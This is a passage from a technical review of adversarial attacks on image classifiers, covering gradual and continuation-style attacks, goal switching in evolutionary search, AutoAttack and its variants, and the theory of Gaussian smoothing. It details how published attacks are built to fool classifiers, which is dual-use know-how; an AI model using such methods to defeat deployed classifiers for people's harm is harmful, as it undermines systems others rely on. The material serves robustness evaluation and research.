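| Humanoid | 110,000 attempts | 33 attempts |

These are medians over five agents per task. They exclude the attempts made during training, which the developers had to run anyway. There were 300,000 such attempts for the humanoid. An outsider without records of these attempts would have to run them too.

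The predictor only has to rank the positions correctly by risk, not estimate how rarely the finished system fails, because multiplying every predicted risk by the same factor leaves the order unchanged. If the early version fails 1,000 times as often as the finished system but in the same positions, it supplies examples of failure 1,000 times faster, and the ranking still applies to the finished system.

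In the lock analogy, this is like practising on older locks whose combinations resemble the one we want to open. Uesato and colleagues say the approach is insufficient if the finished system's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions. It worked well on their two tasks, where the weak and strong systems were stages of a single training run.

### Switching between goals

So far, someone has chosen the intermediate targets in advance. A search can also pursue many goals at once and use progress on one as a starting point for another.

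Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did this with images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They searched for images that a classifier would assign to one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with high confidence, although a person would see only static or abstract patterns. These are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because there was no original photograph and no perturbation budget. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks a stored image at random, alters it randomly and runs the classifier on the result. The new image replaces the stored image of every class for which it scores higher. An altered "lizard" may become the best "starfish" so far, which is called a goal switch, and the search for starfish then continues from that image.

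The same three researchers then used this design in the Innovation Engine, a system that evolves images people can recognise. *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues, 2026) reports that goal switches made up 17.9% of the Innovation Engine's new champions, compared with 63.2% in its own version, which evolves sounds for 521 classes. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) replaces the fixed classes with categories that change during the search, and almost all of its new champions came from other categories.

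These percentages measure how often goals switch, not whether switching helps. With hundreds of classes, a new champion assigned to a class at random would nearly always be in a different class from its parent.

However, Nguyen and colleagues write that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results in their fooling experiments, and that they used MAP-Elites because it takes less computation. They show no data for this comparison, but the claim is plausible for the easier of their tasks. With a classifier of handwritten digits, evolution reached 99.99% confidence within 50 generations, so there was hardly a plateau to cross.

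On ImageNet, the way the program represented an image made a large difference. Median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations when the program altered pixels one by one, but 88.11% after only 5,000 when it altered a formula that generates the whole image. A small change to such a formula can add a stripe or a symmetry across the whole image at once, so the search chooses among different neighbouring images at every step.

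*Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* provides better evidence for intermediate targets. Lehman, Risi and Clune evolved three-dimensional objects and scored them with an image classifier. The search tended to get stuck on very specific classes, such as particular breeds of dog, so they added broader ones, scoring "dog" as the sum of the scores for all the breeds. An object could then make progress towards "dog" before it resembled any one breed. Over ten runs of 70,000 evaluations each, the search with broader classes did better than the search without them. Spending less time on classes that had stopped producing improvements helped even more, so part of the apparent benefit of many goals may come from how the search divides its effort.

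Dean and Cheney (2023), in *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites*, tested goal switching directly by turning it off. Their method, MOVE, evolves an image to resemble a target picture according to 14 measures of image quality. It keeps 100 champions, each judged on its own random selection of the measures, five in this test. A new image replaces a champion if it is better on more than half of that champion's measures. The scores below are averages over all 14, on a scale where a simple search that aims at all of them at once scores 1:

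| What a new image may replace | Score |
|---|---|
| Only its own parent | 1.09 |
| Any one champion | 1.18 |
| Any number of champions | 1.19 |

Switching therefore accounts for about half of the improvement over the simple search. The other half remains when switching is turned off and MOVE is just 100 separate searches on different subsets of the measures. Allowing each image a single switch works almost as well as allowing unlimited switches. The ancestors of a typical final image had passed through nearly half of the 100 positions.

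The 14 measures largely give high scores to the same images, so progress on some is likely to be progress on others. Dean and Cheney expect their results to depend heavily on the task and the target picture, and say that results may differ when goals conflict. An attacker's goals of making an image look less like a cat and more like a dog probably overlap to some extent, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

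### When the signal points the wrong way

A search with plenty of signal can still fail if the signal leads away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time, because following the score is unlikely to uncover a path to it. Their example is a woven finger trap. You have to push your fingers together to loosen it, which looks like a step backwards, because pulling them directly apart tightens it.

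An older definition, from Goldberg in 1987, covers only algorithms that combine partial solutions. Under it, a problem is deceptive if combining good small parts does not lead to the best whole. Lehman and Stanley's definition is broader but vaguer, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable algorithm and a reasonable time. Read literally, it includes the plain lock. But they also describe a deceptive score as one that actively points the wrong way, which excludes plateaus.

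The difference matters in practice because a misleading signal still contains information. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and a counter that shows how many are wrong. A search that tries to raise the count instead of lowering it will have all 20 switches wrong within about 20 tests. Anyone who notices the mistake can then open the lock by flipping every switch. There is no similar shortcut for the plain lock, which has no counter.

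A developer can set a series of graded tasks for a deceptive problem, but Lehman and Stanley object that this takes detailed knowledge of the problem, and that the useful intermediate steps towards ambitious goals may be impossible to identify beforehand. They propose novelty search instead, which ignores the goal and rewards behaviours that differ from those already seen. In a deceptive maze, novelty search took significantly fewer evaluations to produce robots that reached the goal than a search that rewarded progress towards it. It also produced two-legged walkers that went significantly farther than those produced by a goal-based search.

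Novelty search also needs a signal, though a different one. When a robot fails to leave a maze, the program can still compare its final position with earlier ones. On the plain lock, every failure gives the same result, so after the first failure the only new result left to find is the open lock.

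## What have gradual attacks achieved against image classifiers?

Gradual attacks have achieved the most when the attacker sees little of a classifier's output and a direct search has no signal to follow. The attacker can instead start the search at an image that already has the wanted label. Attackers with full access have also tried easing the problem, but they already have a gradient to follow, and easing has gained them only fractions of a percentage point against the best robust classifiers.

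### Holding the label while the image moves

Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, a network that labels 78% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. For each test photograph, they picked a random wrong label and tried to make the network assign it without changing any colour value by more than 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255.

| What the attacker sees | Attack | Success | Median queries |
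|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for every label | Direct, from the original photograph | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | Gradual, from a photograph of the target class | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | Gradual, from a photograph of the target class | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first two rows cover 1,000 photographs and the last covers 100.

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of skiers "dog", but can see only the top label's score. Starting from the skiers gives the attacker a score for "skiing" and none for "dog". The attacker can instead start from a photograph of a dog and use the "dog" score as a signal for as long as "dog" remains the top label.

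Each stage of the attack then resembles a step of a continuation method. The predictor reduces the allowed distance and trims the image to fit, which gives a first guess at a solution to the slightly harder problem. The corrector moves the image along the estimated gradient to raise the score for "dog". If the label changes, the program tries a smaller move. If the smallest move fails, it restores the previous distance and tries a reduction half as large, much like the step-size rule in SciML's software.

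The predictor is cruder than the one in the two-well example, because it ignores the slope of the path and reuses the last image. The corrector is also looser, because it only has to keep the image inside the "dog" region, while an equation solver has to return to one particular curve. This makes the path easier to follow, but the theorems about solution paths no longer apply. The attack also moves in jumps, so its success does not prove that a continuous path of "dog" images connects its start to its end.

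The published settings explain much of the number of queries needed. Going from a distance of 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 stages, and each gradient estimate takes 50 queries, so a run without setbacks needs at least 22,500 queries. When the attacker sees only labels, Ilyas and colleagues replace the missing score by adding slight random noise to the image 50 separate times and counting how often the label stays the same. Each score then takes 50 queries instead of one, which accounts for nearly all of the 54-fold rise from 49,624 to 2.7 million queries.

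They also ran the attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns confidence scores for a varying number of labels. This was the skier demonstration, and it allowed changes of up to 0.1.

In the table, the direct search used fewer queries and succeeded more often than the gradual attack, but it also had more information. The table therefore does not show whether a gradual attack beats a direct one when both have a signal. Ilyas and colleagues did not run the gradual attack with scores for every label, which would have separated the effect of the method from the effect of the extra information.

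Their attack keeps "dog" as the target label throughout and moves the image towards the skiers. In target interpolation, the attacker starts with the image of the skiers and changes the target output in small steps.

### Finding a place to start

In *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) start their targeted attack from a photograph of the target class, because random noise often pushes an image into some wrong class but almost never into one particular class. The attack, which uses only labels, draws a straight line from the original to the photograph and finds where the line crosses the boundary. It tries many small random changes around that point and uses the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads deeper into the target region. It then moves a little way in that direction, draws a new line to the original and finds the new crossing.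 Repeating these steps moves the crossing point along the boundary towards the original, without any schedule for shrinking the distance.

Most later work on such attacks has tried to speed up this shrinking. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a major bottleneck comes earlier, in finding a direction that reaches the target region at all. It considers only changes that raise or lower each colour value by the same amount r, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

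To find a direction, GuidedRay takes a photograph of the target class and adds noise to it, rotates it, crops it or alters its colours. It records whether each value is above or below the original's, and tests one image in the resulting direction. If the classifier doesn't give that image the target label, GuidedRay tries another variation. Once a direction works, Ray Search flips blocks of signs and keeps the flips that allow a smaller distance r. This second stage still keeps the target label while reducing the distance, so GuidedRay improves only the start of a gradual attack.

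On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 0.03 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay obtained the chosen label for 81.0% of images, compared with 69.5% for the best of five rival attacks. On ImageNet, with a very generous limit of 0.2 (51 steps out of 255), the figures were 40.2% and 35.5%.

Yuan and colleagues also changed one stage at a time. RayS, the older attack from which Ray Search comes, starts without a photograph of the target class. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10:

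| Start | Second stage | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target photograph (RayS) | Ray Search | 14.1% | 38.9% |
| Varied target photograph | Random flips of signs | 14.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied target photograph (GuidedRay) | Ray Search | 31.3% | 81.0% |

With 5,000 queries, the better start adds 42 percentage points and the better second stage adds about 12. With 1,000 queries, the two matter almost equally. The comparison overstates the benefit of the better start, because RayS was designed for untargeted attacks and has no information about the target class. However, RayS improved only modestly when Yuan and colleagues gave it a direction from one target photograph, on a different dataset. Using varied starting directions seems to matter more than starting from a single good one.

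Part of this bottleneck arises because GuidedRay keeps only the signs of the differences between the two photographs, and the image it builds from them often loses the target label. The attack by Ilyas and colleagues avoids this problem by starting from the target photograph itself, such as a photograph of a dog, which already has the label "dog". It is unclear how often GuidedRay's image loses the label. In one ImageNet experiment, only 10.1% of target photographs gave a usable direction after a scan of 200 distances, while in another, 47.2% passed a test at a single distance. One possible explanation for the gap is that only the scan trimmed colour values to the valid range, since the description of the single-distance test doesn't mention trimming.

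Success still depends on the starting point. Giving GuidedRay 30 target photographs instead of one raised its success rate on ImageNet from 40.2% to 77.4%.

### Lowering a penalty

An attacker with white-box access already has a signal to follow, so easing has to be justified by the better paths it finds. Zhu and colleagues' attack provides a test of this because it uses a falling penalty on the number of changes. They allowed each input value to change by at most 0.05.

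The comparison used targeted attacks on two undefended networks, a small one for CIFAR-10 and Inception-v3 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed an average of 165 of the 3,072 numbers in an image, 42.91% fewer than GreedyFool, the next best method. On ImageNet, it changed 2,706 of about 268,000, which was 75.03% fewer. Every method fooled the classifier every time, so the attack's advantage was that it made fewer changes. It took an average of 23 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, against 0.4 for GreedyFool, although two methods that rerun the whole attack to search for a good penalty took 100 and 143 seconds.

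A separate experiment shows how much of this came from lowering the penalty in stages. The figures are the average numbers of changes:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same solver, with a search for one good penalty | 283 | 13,582 |
| Falling penalty alone | 223 | 16,343 |
| Falling penalty with extra controls | 168 | 2,889 |

The falling penalty alone reduced the number of changes by 21% on CIFAR-10 but increased it by 20% on ImageNet. It also did worse on ImageNet than GreedyFool, which needed about 10,800 changes in the main comparison. The large gain on ImageNet appeared only after Zhu and colleagues added two controls.

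The first control caps how many numbers can newly change at each stage. At each step, the solver keeps a change only if its estimated benefit exceeds a penalty. The same penalty applies to every number, so lowering it slightly can make many changes worthwhile at once, and the solution then changes abruptly instead of gradually. The cap prevents this by keeping only the largest changes.

The second control detects when the search is stuck in a local minimum, which can happen because the problem is not convex. If the average change is well below the permitted 0.05, the attack is altering many numbers by less than it could. The program then tightens the cap and runs ordinary gradient descent on the numbers it has already changed, to push the search out of the minimum.

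How much credit easing deserves depends on whether we count the cap as part of continuation. That would be reasonable, since the cap works like a step-size rule in an equation solver. The push is part of direct search. Zhu and colleagues added the cap and the push together, so their experiment does not separate the two effects.

### AutoAttack, the direct search to beat

These networks had no defence. For robust classifiers the usual test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled from four attacks:

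- APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, aimed at any wrong label
- a second APGD, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary
- Square Attack, which sees only scores and tries random square-shaped changes, with up to 5,000 queries

A classifier counts as fooled on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. The settings are the same for every classifier, so a developer cannot weaken the test by tuning the attacks badly.

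APGD starts with steps twice as large as the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if its best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image so far. APGD is a direct search rather than a gradual attack, because its steps shrink but the problem it solves stays the same.

The second APGD also uses a different loss. It divides the difference between the correct and target scores by a gap between high-ranking scores, so multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the loss. This avoids the kind of vanishing gradient that protected the ballot classifiers. Croce and Hein compared the untargeted form of this loss with the standard one on 43 models. With the standard loss, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version and 54.00% with adaptive steps. Changing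 the loss as well lowered it to 48.53%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It has since become the standard test on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers.

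### Widening the budget for a while

One version of AutoAttack does ease the problem. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) adapts AutoAttack to the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, and limits this sum to 12 for CIFAR-10. The most damaging changes tend to lie on the edges and corners of the permitted set, which a search can take many steps to reach. With a larger limit, the same changes lie well inside the set.

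The adapted APGD therefore runs 30% of its steps with a limit of 36, another 30% with a limit of 24 and the rest with the true limit of 12. Each time the limit drops, it moves the current image to the nearest image within the new limit and continues from there. This is continuation in the perturbation budget. The attack starts from the original photograph and has full access to the classifier.

Croce and Hein compared the eased attack with the same attack held to a limit of 12 throughout. Easing improved the attack further on two robust CIFAR-10 models, though they plot the improvement without giving numbers. They then ran the eased attack for up to 100 steps on 12 models, and it produced the lowest robust accuracy on 11. That result doesn't isolate the effect of easing, because the attack also had a better way of moving images back within the limit and a better way of choosing which pixel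 values to change. The ℓ₁ form of APGD is still in use. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) runs the version from AutoAttack's official code, alongside an older attack called SLIDE, on four adversarially trained classifiers.

For the more common ℓ∞ norm, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, widen and restore the budget repeatedly. Their attack takes 150 steps towards each target label, in five rounds of 30. In the first ten steps of each round the budget is wider than it should be. It then returns to normal, except for a single step in which it is narrower. With a budget of 8/255, their rules give these values:

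| Round | Budget in the first ten steps | Budget in the single narrow step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12/255 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 10/255 | 6/255 |
| 3 | 9/255 | 7/255 |
| 4 | 8.5/255 | 7.5/255 |
| 5 | 8.25/255 | 7.75/255 |

After every step, the program trims a copy of the image to the true budget and checks whether the copy fools the classifier, so every success it counts is valid.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the wider budget lets the search escape local optima. They also point out that it enlarges the search space, by a factor that works out to about 10⁵⁴¹ for a CIFAR-10 image in the first round. The second argument is weak because nearly all of the added space lies outside the true budget and so contains no valid solutions.

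The attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of the 105 robust RobustBench models tested, while running the classifier about 38 times less often and computing about 16 times fewer gradients. The reductions were small. For the top CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy fell from 73.71% to 73.59%.

Much of the speed-up comes from AutoAttack's thoroughness. On one of the networks, targeted APGD alone reduced robust accuracy to 67.78%. All four attacks together reduced it only to 67.73%, and required eight times as many runs of the classifier.

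On that network, the new attack succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did and on 18 more. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different random seeds. It failed every time on ten images and succeeded in 5% to 47% of runs on the other eight. They had picked the 18 because AutoAttack had already failed on them once, which biases its average success rate downward, but bad luck is a poor explanation for 100 failures in a row on each of ten images.

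### What easing contributes

To test whether their attack found those images because the budget changed, Pan and colleagues ran it again with the budget fixed and everything else the same, on three leading models for CIFAR-10 and three for CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy was 0.12 to 0.27 percentage points higher, meaning the attack succeeded on 12 to 27 fewer images out of 10,000.

Without easing, the attack did no better than AutoAttack on any of the six models, so its whole advantage in robust accuracy comes from easing. But easing accounts for very few of the images that the attack fools. One of the CIFAR-100 networks labels 72.58% of unaltered images correctly. The attack reduces this to 38.85% with a fixed budget and to 38.67% when easing changes the budget, so easing contributes about 0.5% of the attack's successes.

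Even this small gain may not come from widening the budget, because the version without easing also lacks the narrow steps. When Pan and colleagues added the same changes to AutoAttack's APGD, robust accuracy fell by only 0.03 and 0.05 points on the two networks they tried. They conclude that the benefit of easing depends on the attack it is added to.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, found gains of a similar size without making the attack gradual. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong labels with the highest scores, but the highest-scoring wrong label does not always have the nearest boundary. Suppose an image scores 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 6 for "truck". If the gap to "dog" closes at a rate of 1 per unit of distance and the gap to "truck" at a rate of 4, the boundary with "dog" is 2 units away and the boundary with "truck" only 1. MALT divides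 the gap by the rate for each of the 100 highest-scoring wrong labels, then runs ordinary APGD on the nine labels with the smallest results.

On nine robust models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did. It lowered robust accuracy by up to 0.07 points more and ran about five times faster on ImageNet. For two of the images where only MALT succeeded, the successful target classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score, so AutoAttack never tried them. To isolate the effect of target choice, Melamed and colleagues ran the same APGD attack on one ImageNet model with each method's targets. Robust accuracy was 59.94% with AutoAttack's targets and 59.84% with MALT's.

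Both research teams tested the same three networks for CIFAR-100, which allows a direct comparison. The figures are robust accuracies in percent, so lower means a stronger attack, and the names are those of the networks' lead developers:

| Network | AutoAttack | MALT | Pan and colleagues, fixed budget | Pan and colleagues, changing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, larger | 42.67 | 42.66 | 42.76 | 42.57 |
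| Cui | 39.18 | 39.18 | 39.27 | 39.13 |
| Wang, smaller | 38.83 | 38.79 | 38.85 | 38.67 |

The changing budget is slightly ahead here, but MALT was ahead on a fourth network, where it reduced robust accuracy to 36.81%, against 36.87%. These differences are so small that details such as random seeds could affect them, and neither team reports how much robust accuracy varies from run to run.

The attack by Pan and colleagues also chooses its targets differently from AutoAttack, ranking the wrong labels by their scores after a quick first attack has altered the image. This difference might explain some of the ten images on which AutoAttack never fooled the classifier. The fixed-budget experiment can't rule that out, because it reports only totals and not which images were misclassified.

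Melamed and colleagues followed the scores of robust networks from an image to a nearby fooling image and found that a straight-line estimate predicted them closely. This may explain why easing adds so little, since a nearly straight slope has few places where a direct search could get trapped. The scores were less straight for one of the images on which AutoAttack had failed, and Melamed and colleagues suspect that this is typical of images that are hard to fool. If so, easing should help with a few hard-to-fool images and make almost no difference to the rest, which fits the results.

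Neither set of results covers target interpolation, because each attack run keeps the same target label throughout. The effects of changing the budget don't show what effect changing the target would have.

### How the best robust models fare

In tests by Pan and colleagues, the strongest models kept the correct label on 73.59% of CIFAR-10 images and 42.57% of CIFAR-100 images under a perturbation budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, with half that budget, the best model kept the correct label on just under 60%. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model therefore misclassified more than a quarter of the images, either before any attack or under a known one.

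Better attacks have lowered these figures only slightly. On the top ImageNet model, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger than the attack with a changing budget, reducing accuracy to 59.64% rather than 59.70%. The largest drop among the 50 models whose results Pan and colleagues list was 0.71 points, from 68.06% to 67.35%. That drop put the model behind one it had beaten under AutoAttack, so a slightly stronger attack can matter when choosing between models with similar scores.

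Attackers who see only labels do far worse against robust models. With 5,000 queries again, GuidedRay obtained the chosen label for 81.0% of images on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but for only 5.7% on an adversarially trained network of the same design. Its success rate was also 5.7% against a network trained with TRADES, and no rival attack in that test exceeded 1.3%. These attacks had to produce a chosen label with few queries and no scores, so their failures are not evidence that the other 94.3% of images are safe.

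## When does smoothing a landscape lead to the right minimum, and when to the wrong one?

Most of the attacks so far searched a classifier's unmodified landscape. Xu's attack, which uses a shrinking cloud of random points, instead starts on a blurred landscape and restores the detail in stages. This is graduated optimisation, a form of continuation in which the easy problem is a blurred copy of the hard one.

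Most work on smoothing is about finding minima, so we define f(x) as the negative of the target label's score. A region of inputs that fool the classifier is then a well in f, and the attacker is looking for a deep one.

### Averaging over noise

Gaussian smoothing replaces the height at x with the average height over a random cloud of points around x:

F(x, s) = average of f(x + su)

Each entry of u is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, so s sets the width of the cloud. The program minimises F for a large s, reduces s, minimises again starting from the last solution, and repeats until s is close to zero and F almost equals f.

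Averaging removes bumps narrower than the cloud because the cloud covers their high and low parts at once. *chisao* (2026) describes this as separating a function's overall shape from its fine oscillations. Averaging multiplies the height of a ripple of wavelength L by exp(−2π²s²/L²), which leaves 29% of the height when s = L/4 and 0.7% when s = L/2. A valley much wider than the cloud hardly changes.

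Gaussian smoothing leads to the global minimum of the two-well landscape V(x) = x⁴/4 − 3x²/2 − x. Averaging V over the Gaussian cloud of standard deviation s gives x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − x plus a constant, with a = 3 − 3s². At s = 1, a is 0 and the landscape has a single well. Shrinking s to zero raises a to 3, so smoothing follows the same good route as before.

The lowest point of a smoothed landscape can be a bad solution to the original problem. Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster (2024), in *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)*, plot x⁴ − 2x² + cos(2πx), whose two deepest minima are at about 0.54 and −0.54. Once the smoothing parameter s reaches about 0.58, the smoothed function has only one minimum, at x = 0, which is a local maximum of the original. As s shrinks, this minimum splits into two, which move toward the two deepest minima of the original. *Consensus-based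 optimization (CBO)* (2026), a paper on robotics, gives such shifts in the minimum as the reason to start with strong smoothing and then reduce it.

### Finding the slope from function values

Computing the average exactly is impractical for an image with thousands of numbers, but a program can estimate its slope by sampling. Iwakiri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Single Loop Gaussian Homotopy Method for Non-convex Optimization*, use the formula

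slope of F at x = average of u × [f(x + su) − f(x)] / s

The program draws random steps and weights each one by how much f rises along it. Uphill steps get positive weights and downhill steps get negative ones, so the weighted average points uphill and the program moves the opposite way. This method needs only the values of f. Ilyas and colleagues estimated gradients in the same way, using random changes with a fixed width.

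In high dimensions, a single draw gives a very poor estimate of the gradient. If f is a linear function of d variables, the squared length of the estimate is on average (d + 2) times that of the true gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, the estimate is typically about 55 times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of it points in irrelevant directions. Only the average of many draws, or of many small steps, gives a useful direction.

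Smoothing can also extend a signal onto a plateau. Suppose an attacker sees only labels, and the boundary of the "dog" region is nearly flat. At a distance s from the boundary, 16% of noisy copies of the image fall in the "dog" region. At 2s the share is 2.3%, and at 5s it is about three in ten million. The attacker can count "dog" labels and climb towards the boundary from two or three cloud widths away, but not from much farther. (Defenders count labels under noise too, in a method called randomised smoothing, to certify that a label is stable.)

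### Conditions that guarantee the global minimum

Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, proved that graduated optimisation finds the global minimum of a certain class of functions. They average over a ball of radius s instead of a Gaussian cloud, and halve s at each stage. A function belongs to the class if it meets two conditions for every s:

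1. The lowest point of the function smoothed with radius s is within s/2 of a lowest point for radius s/2.
2. Within a distance 3s of its lowest point, the smoothed function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed bowl.

Suppose the stage with s = 1 has ended within 0.25 of its lowest point. By the first condition, the lowest point for s = 0.5 is at most 0.5 from the old one, so it is within 0.75 of the current position. The next stage searches only within 0.75 of where it starts, so it stays within 1.5 of that lowest point. This is three times the new radius of 0.5, so by the second condition the whole search stays inside a single bowl, where the program can't get stuck. The same argument applies to the next stage.

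To get within ε of the lowest possible value, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps if it can compute gradients, and d²/ε⁴ if it has only function values. Both figures leave out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the curvature of the bowl. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many steps with gradients and 16 times as many without. The extra factor of d²/ε² comes from noise in the estimated slope. Hazan and colleagues' estimate can be as large as d/s times the largest value of f, and the number of steps grows with the square of that size. The final s must be proportional to ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, d² is about 9.4 million. These step counts are upper limits, and a real search may be much faster.

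Iwakiri and colleagues object that the class covers only a small part of all non-convex functions, and that it is hard to check whether a given function belongs to it. The theorem therefore does little to help an attacker predict whether smoothing will work on a classifier.

Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, derived a bound that applies more widely:

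final height ≤ w₁ × (lowest height of the smoothed function) + w₂ × √α

The weights w₁ and w₂ do not depend on the function. The number α, called the optimisation complexity, adds up the strength of the function's ripples and gives much more weight to short wavelengths. A function with little fine detail has a small α, so the search must end at a fairly low value. For a function built from Gaussian bumps of equal width, α has an explicit formula, so we can work out the worst case without running the search. The bound assumes that a continuous solution path exists, and it does not guarantee the global minimum. Hazan and colleagues note that its margin of error depends on the function and does not shrink to zero.

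### A deep narrow well and a shallow wide one

Consider a landscape with two wells five units apart:

f(x) = −2 exp(−x²/0.02) − exp(−(x − 5)²/2)

The well at x = 0 has depth 2 and width 0.1, and the one at x = 5 has depth 1 and width 1. Smoothing makes a Gaussian well of width w wider and shallower. By a formula that Mobahi and Fisher use, it multiplies the depth by w/√(w² + s²), which gives these depths:

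| s | Narrow well | Wide well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

At s = 2, the two wells have merged into a single minimum at about x = 4.93. As s shrinks, the search follows this minimum to x = 5, where f = −1. The narrow well reappears as a separate minimum at s ≈ 1.45 and becomes the deeper one at s ≈ 0.18, but by then it is 28 cloud widths from the search, so no sample will land in it. As on the bad route through the earlier landscape, the search succeeds at every stage but ends at the wrong minimum.

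This is consistent with the theorem of Hazan and colleagues, because the function breaks their first condition. When s falls past 0.18, the lowest point jumps five units, far more than the s/2 they allow. It also fits a result in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Viewpoint of Graduated Optimization* (Li, Wu and Zhang, 2023) that the lowest points of the smoothed functions approach those of the original as the smoothing goes to zero. Here the lowest point does end up in the narrow well, but the search misses it because it follows a local minimum from stage to stage and can't jump to another.

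When s is much larger than both widths, each well's remaining depth is roughly depth × width / s. Heavy smoothing therefore leaves the well with the larger area deeper, and the wide well's area is five times larger. The originally deeper well almost disappears in this example, although Starnes and colleagues describe Gaussian smoothing as tending to remove shallow minima regardless of their width.

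### Giving depth more weight

One remedy, which Xu's attack also uses, is to exaggerate differences in depth before smoothing. *Global Optimization with A Power-Transformed Objective and Gaussian Smoothing* (Xu, 2024) turns the problem into a search for the highest point and raises every height to a power N. In our example, the wells become hills of height 2 and 1. With N = 4, the heights become 16 and 1, and both hills become half as wide. Smoothing with s = 1 then reduces the heights to 0.80 and 0.45, so the search goes to the correct hill, the narrow one. With N = 3, the wide hill is still higher after smoothing, at 0.50 compared with 0.46.

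Xu proves that if the function has a single highest point, a large enough N works for any fixed s. Within a chosen region, every point where the smoothed landscape is flat then lies as close to the true maximum as we like, so the program doesn't have to shrink the cloud.

But a large power makes the estimated slope depend on a few rare samples. In *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2026) used a one-dimensional function to test a version of Xu's method that replaces powers with exponentials. It was accurate only in a narrow range of amplification strengths. Their own method, which allows gentler transformations and noise that produces more distant samples, stayed accurate over several orders of magnitude of that strength.

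*Global Convergence of Sampling-Based Nonconvex Optimization through Diffusion-Style Smoothing* (Yi, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also gives low points extra weight. It smooths exp(−f/λ) instead of f, then takes the logarithm to recover a landscape. The smaller λ is, the more the deepest points dominate. *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* (2026) takes a similar approach. Yi and colleagues prove that a wider cloud enlarges the bowl around the global minimum, but the bowl's lowest point can then drift farther from the true minimum. Their algorithm therefore starts wide and gradually reduces both s and λ. On a standard test function with 200 variables and a true minimum of zero, it reached about 1,700, while two established methods stopped above 3,600.

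Yi and colleagues' proof assumes that nearly all of the weight exp(−f/λ) already lies near the global minimum, in a region where f is a single bowl. This assumption favours a deep, wide minimum. They leave landscapes with several competing minima to future work.

### What changes in many dimensions

If the wells are equally wide in every direction, smoothing in d dimensions multiplies each well's depth by its one-dimensional shrinkage factor raised to the power d. With d = 10 and s = 1, the wide well keeps a depth of 0.031 and the narrow one 0.0000000002. The narrow well is deeper only when s is below 0.039 in 10 dimensions, or below about 0.002 in 3,072 dimensions.

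Raising the heights to a power still works in theory, but in ten dimensions it takes N = 34 instead of 4. In practice, it fails when the average is estimated from samples. Even if we centre a cloud of width 1 on the narrow well, only about one sample in 100 billion is within 0.1 of the centre in all ten coordinates. The exact average includes the well, but a program that estimates the average from a few thousand samples will almost certainly miss it.

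Smoothing flattens a well most when the well is narrow in many directions at once. A well that is narrow in only one direction can still survive. Suppose the deep well has width 0.1 in one direction and width 1 in the other nine. Smoothing with s = 1 then leaves it 28% as deep as the wide well, the same ratio as in one dimension.

For an attacker, smoothing therefore works well for finding fooling regions that are broad in most directions, but it tends to miss narrow, isolated ones. A plain gradient attack could still find a narrow region if it happened to start nearby. Only experiments, not the mathematics of smoothing, can show whether real fooling regions are broad.

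### Smoothed attacks on image classifiers

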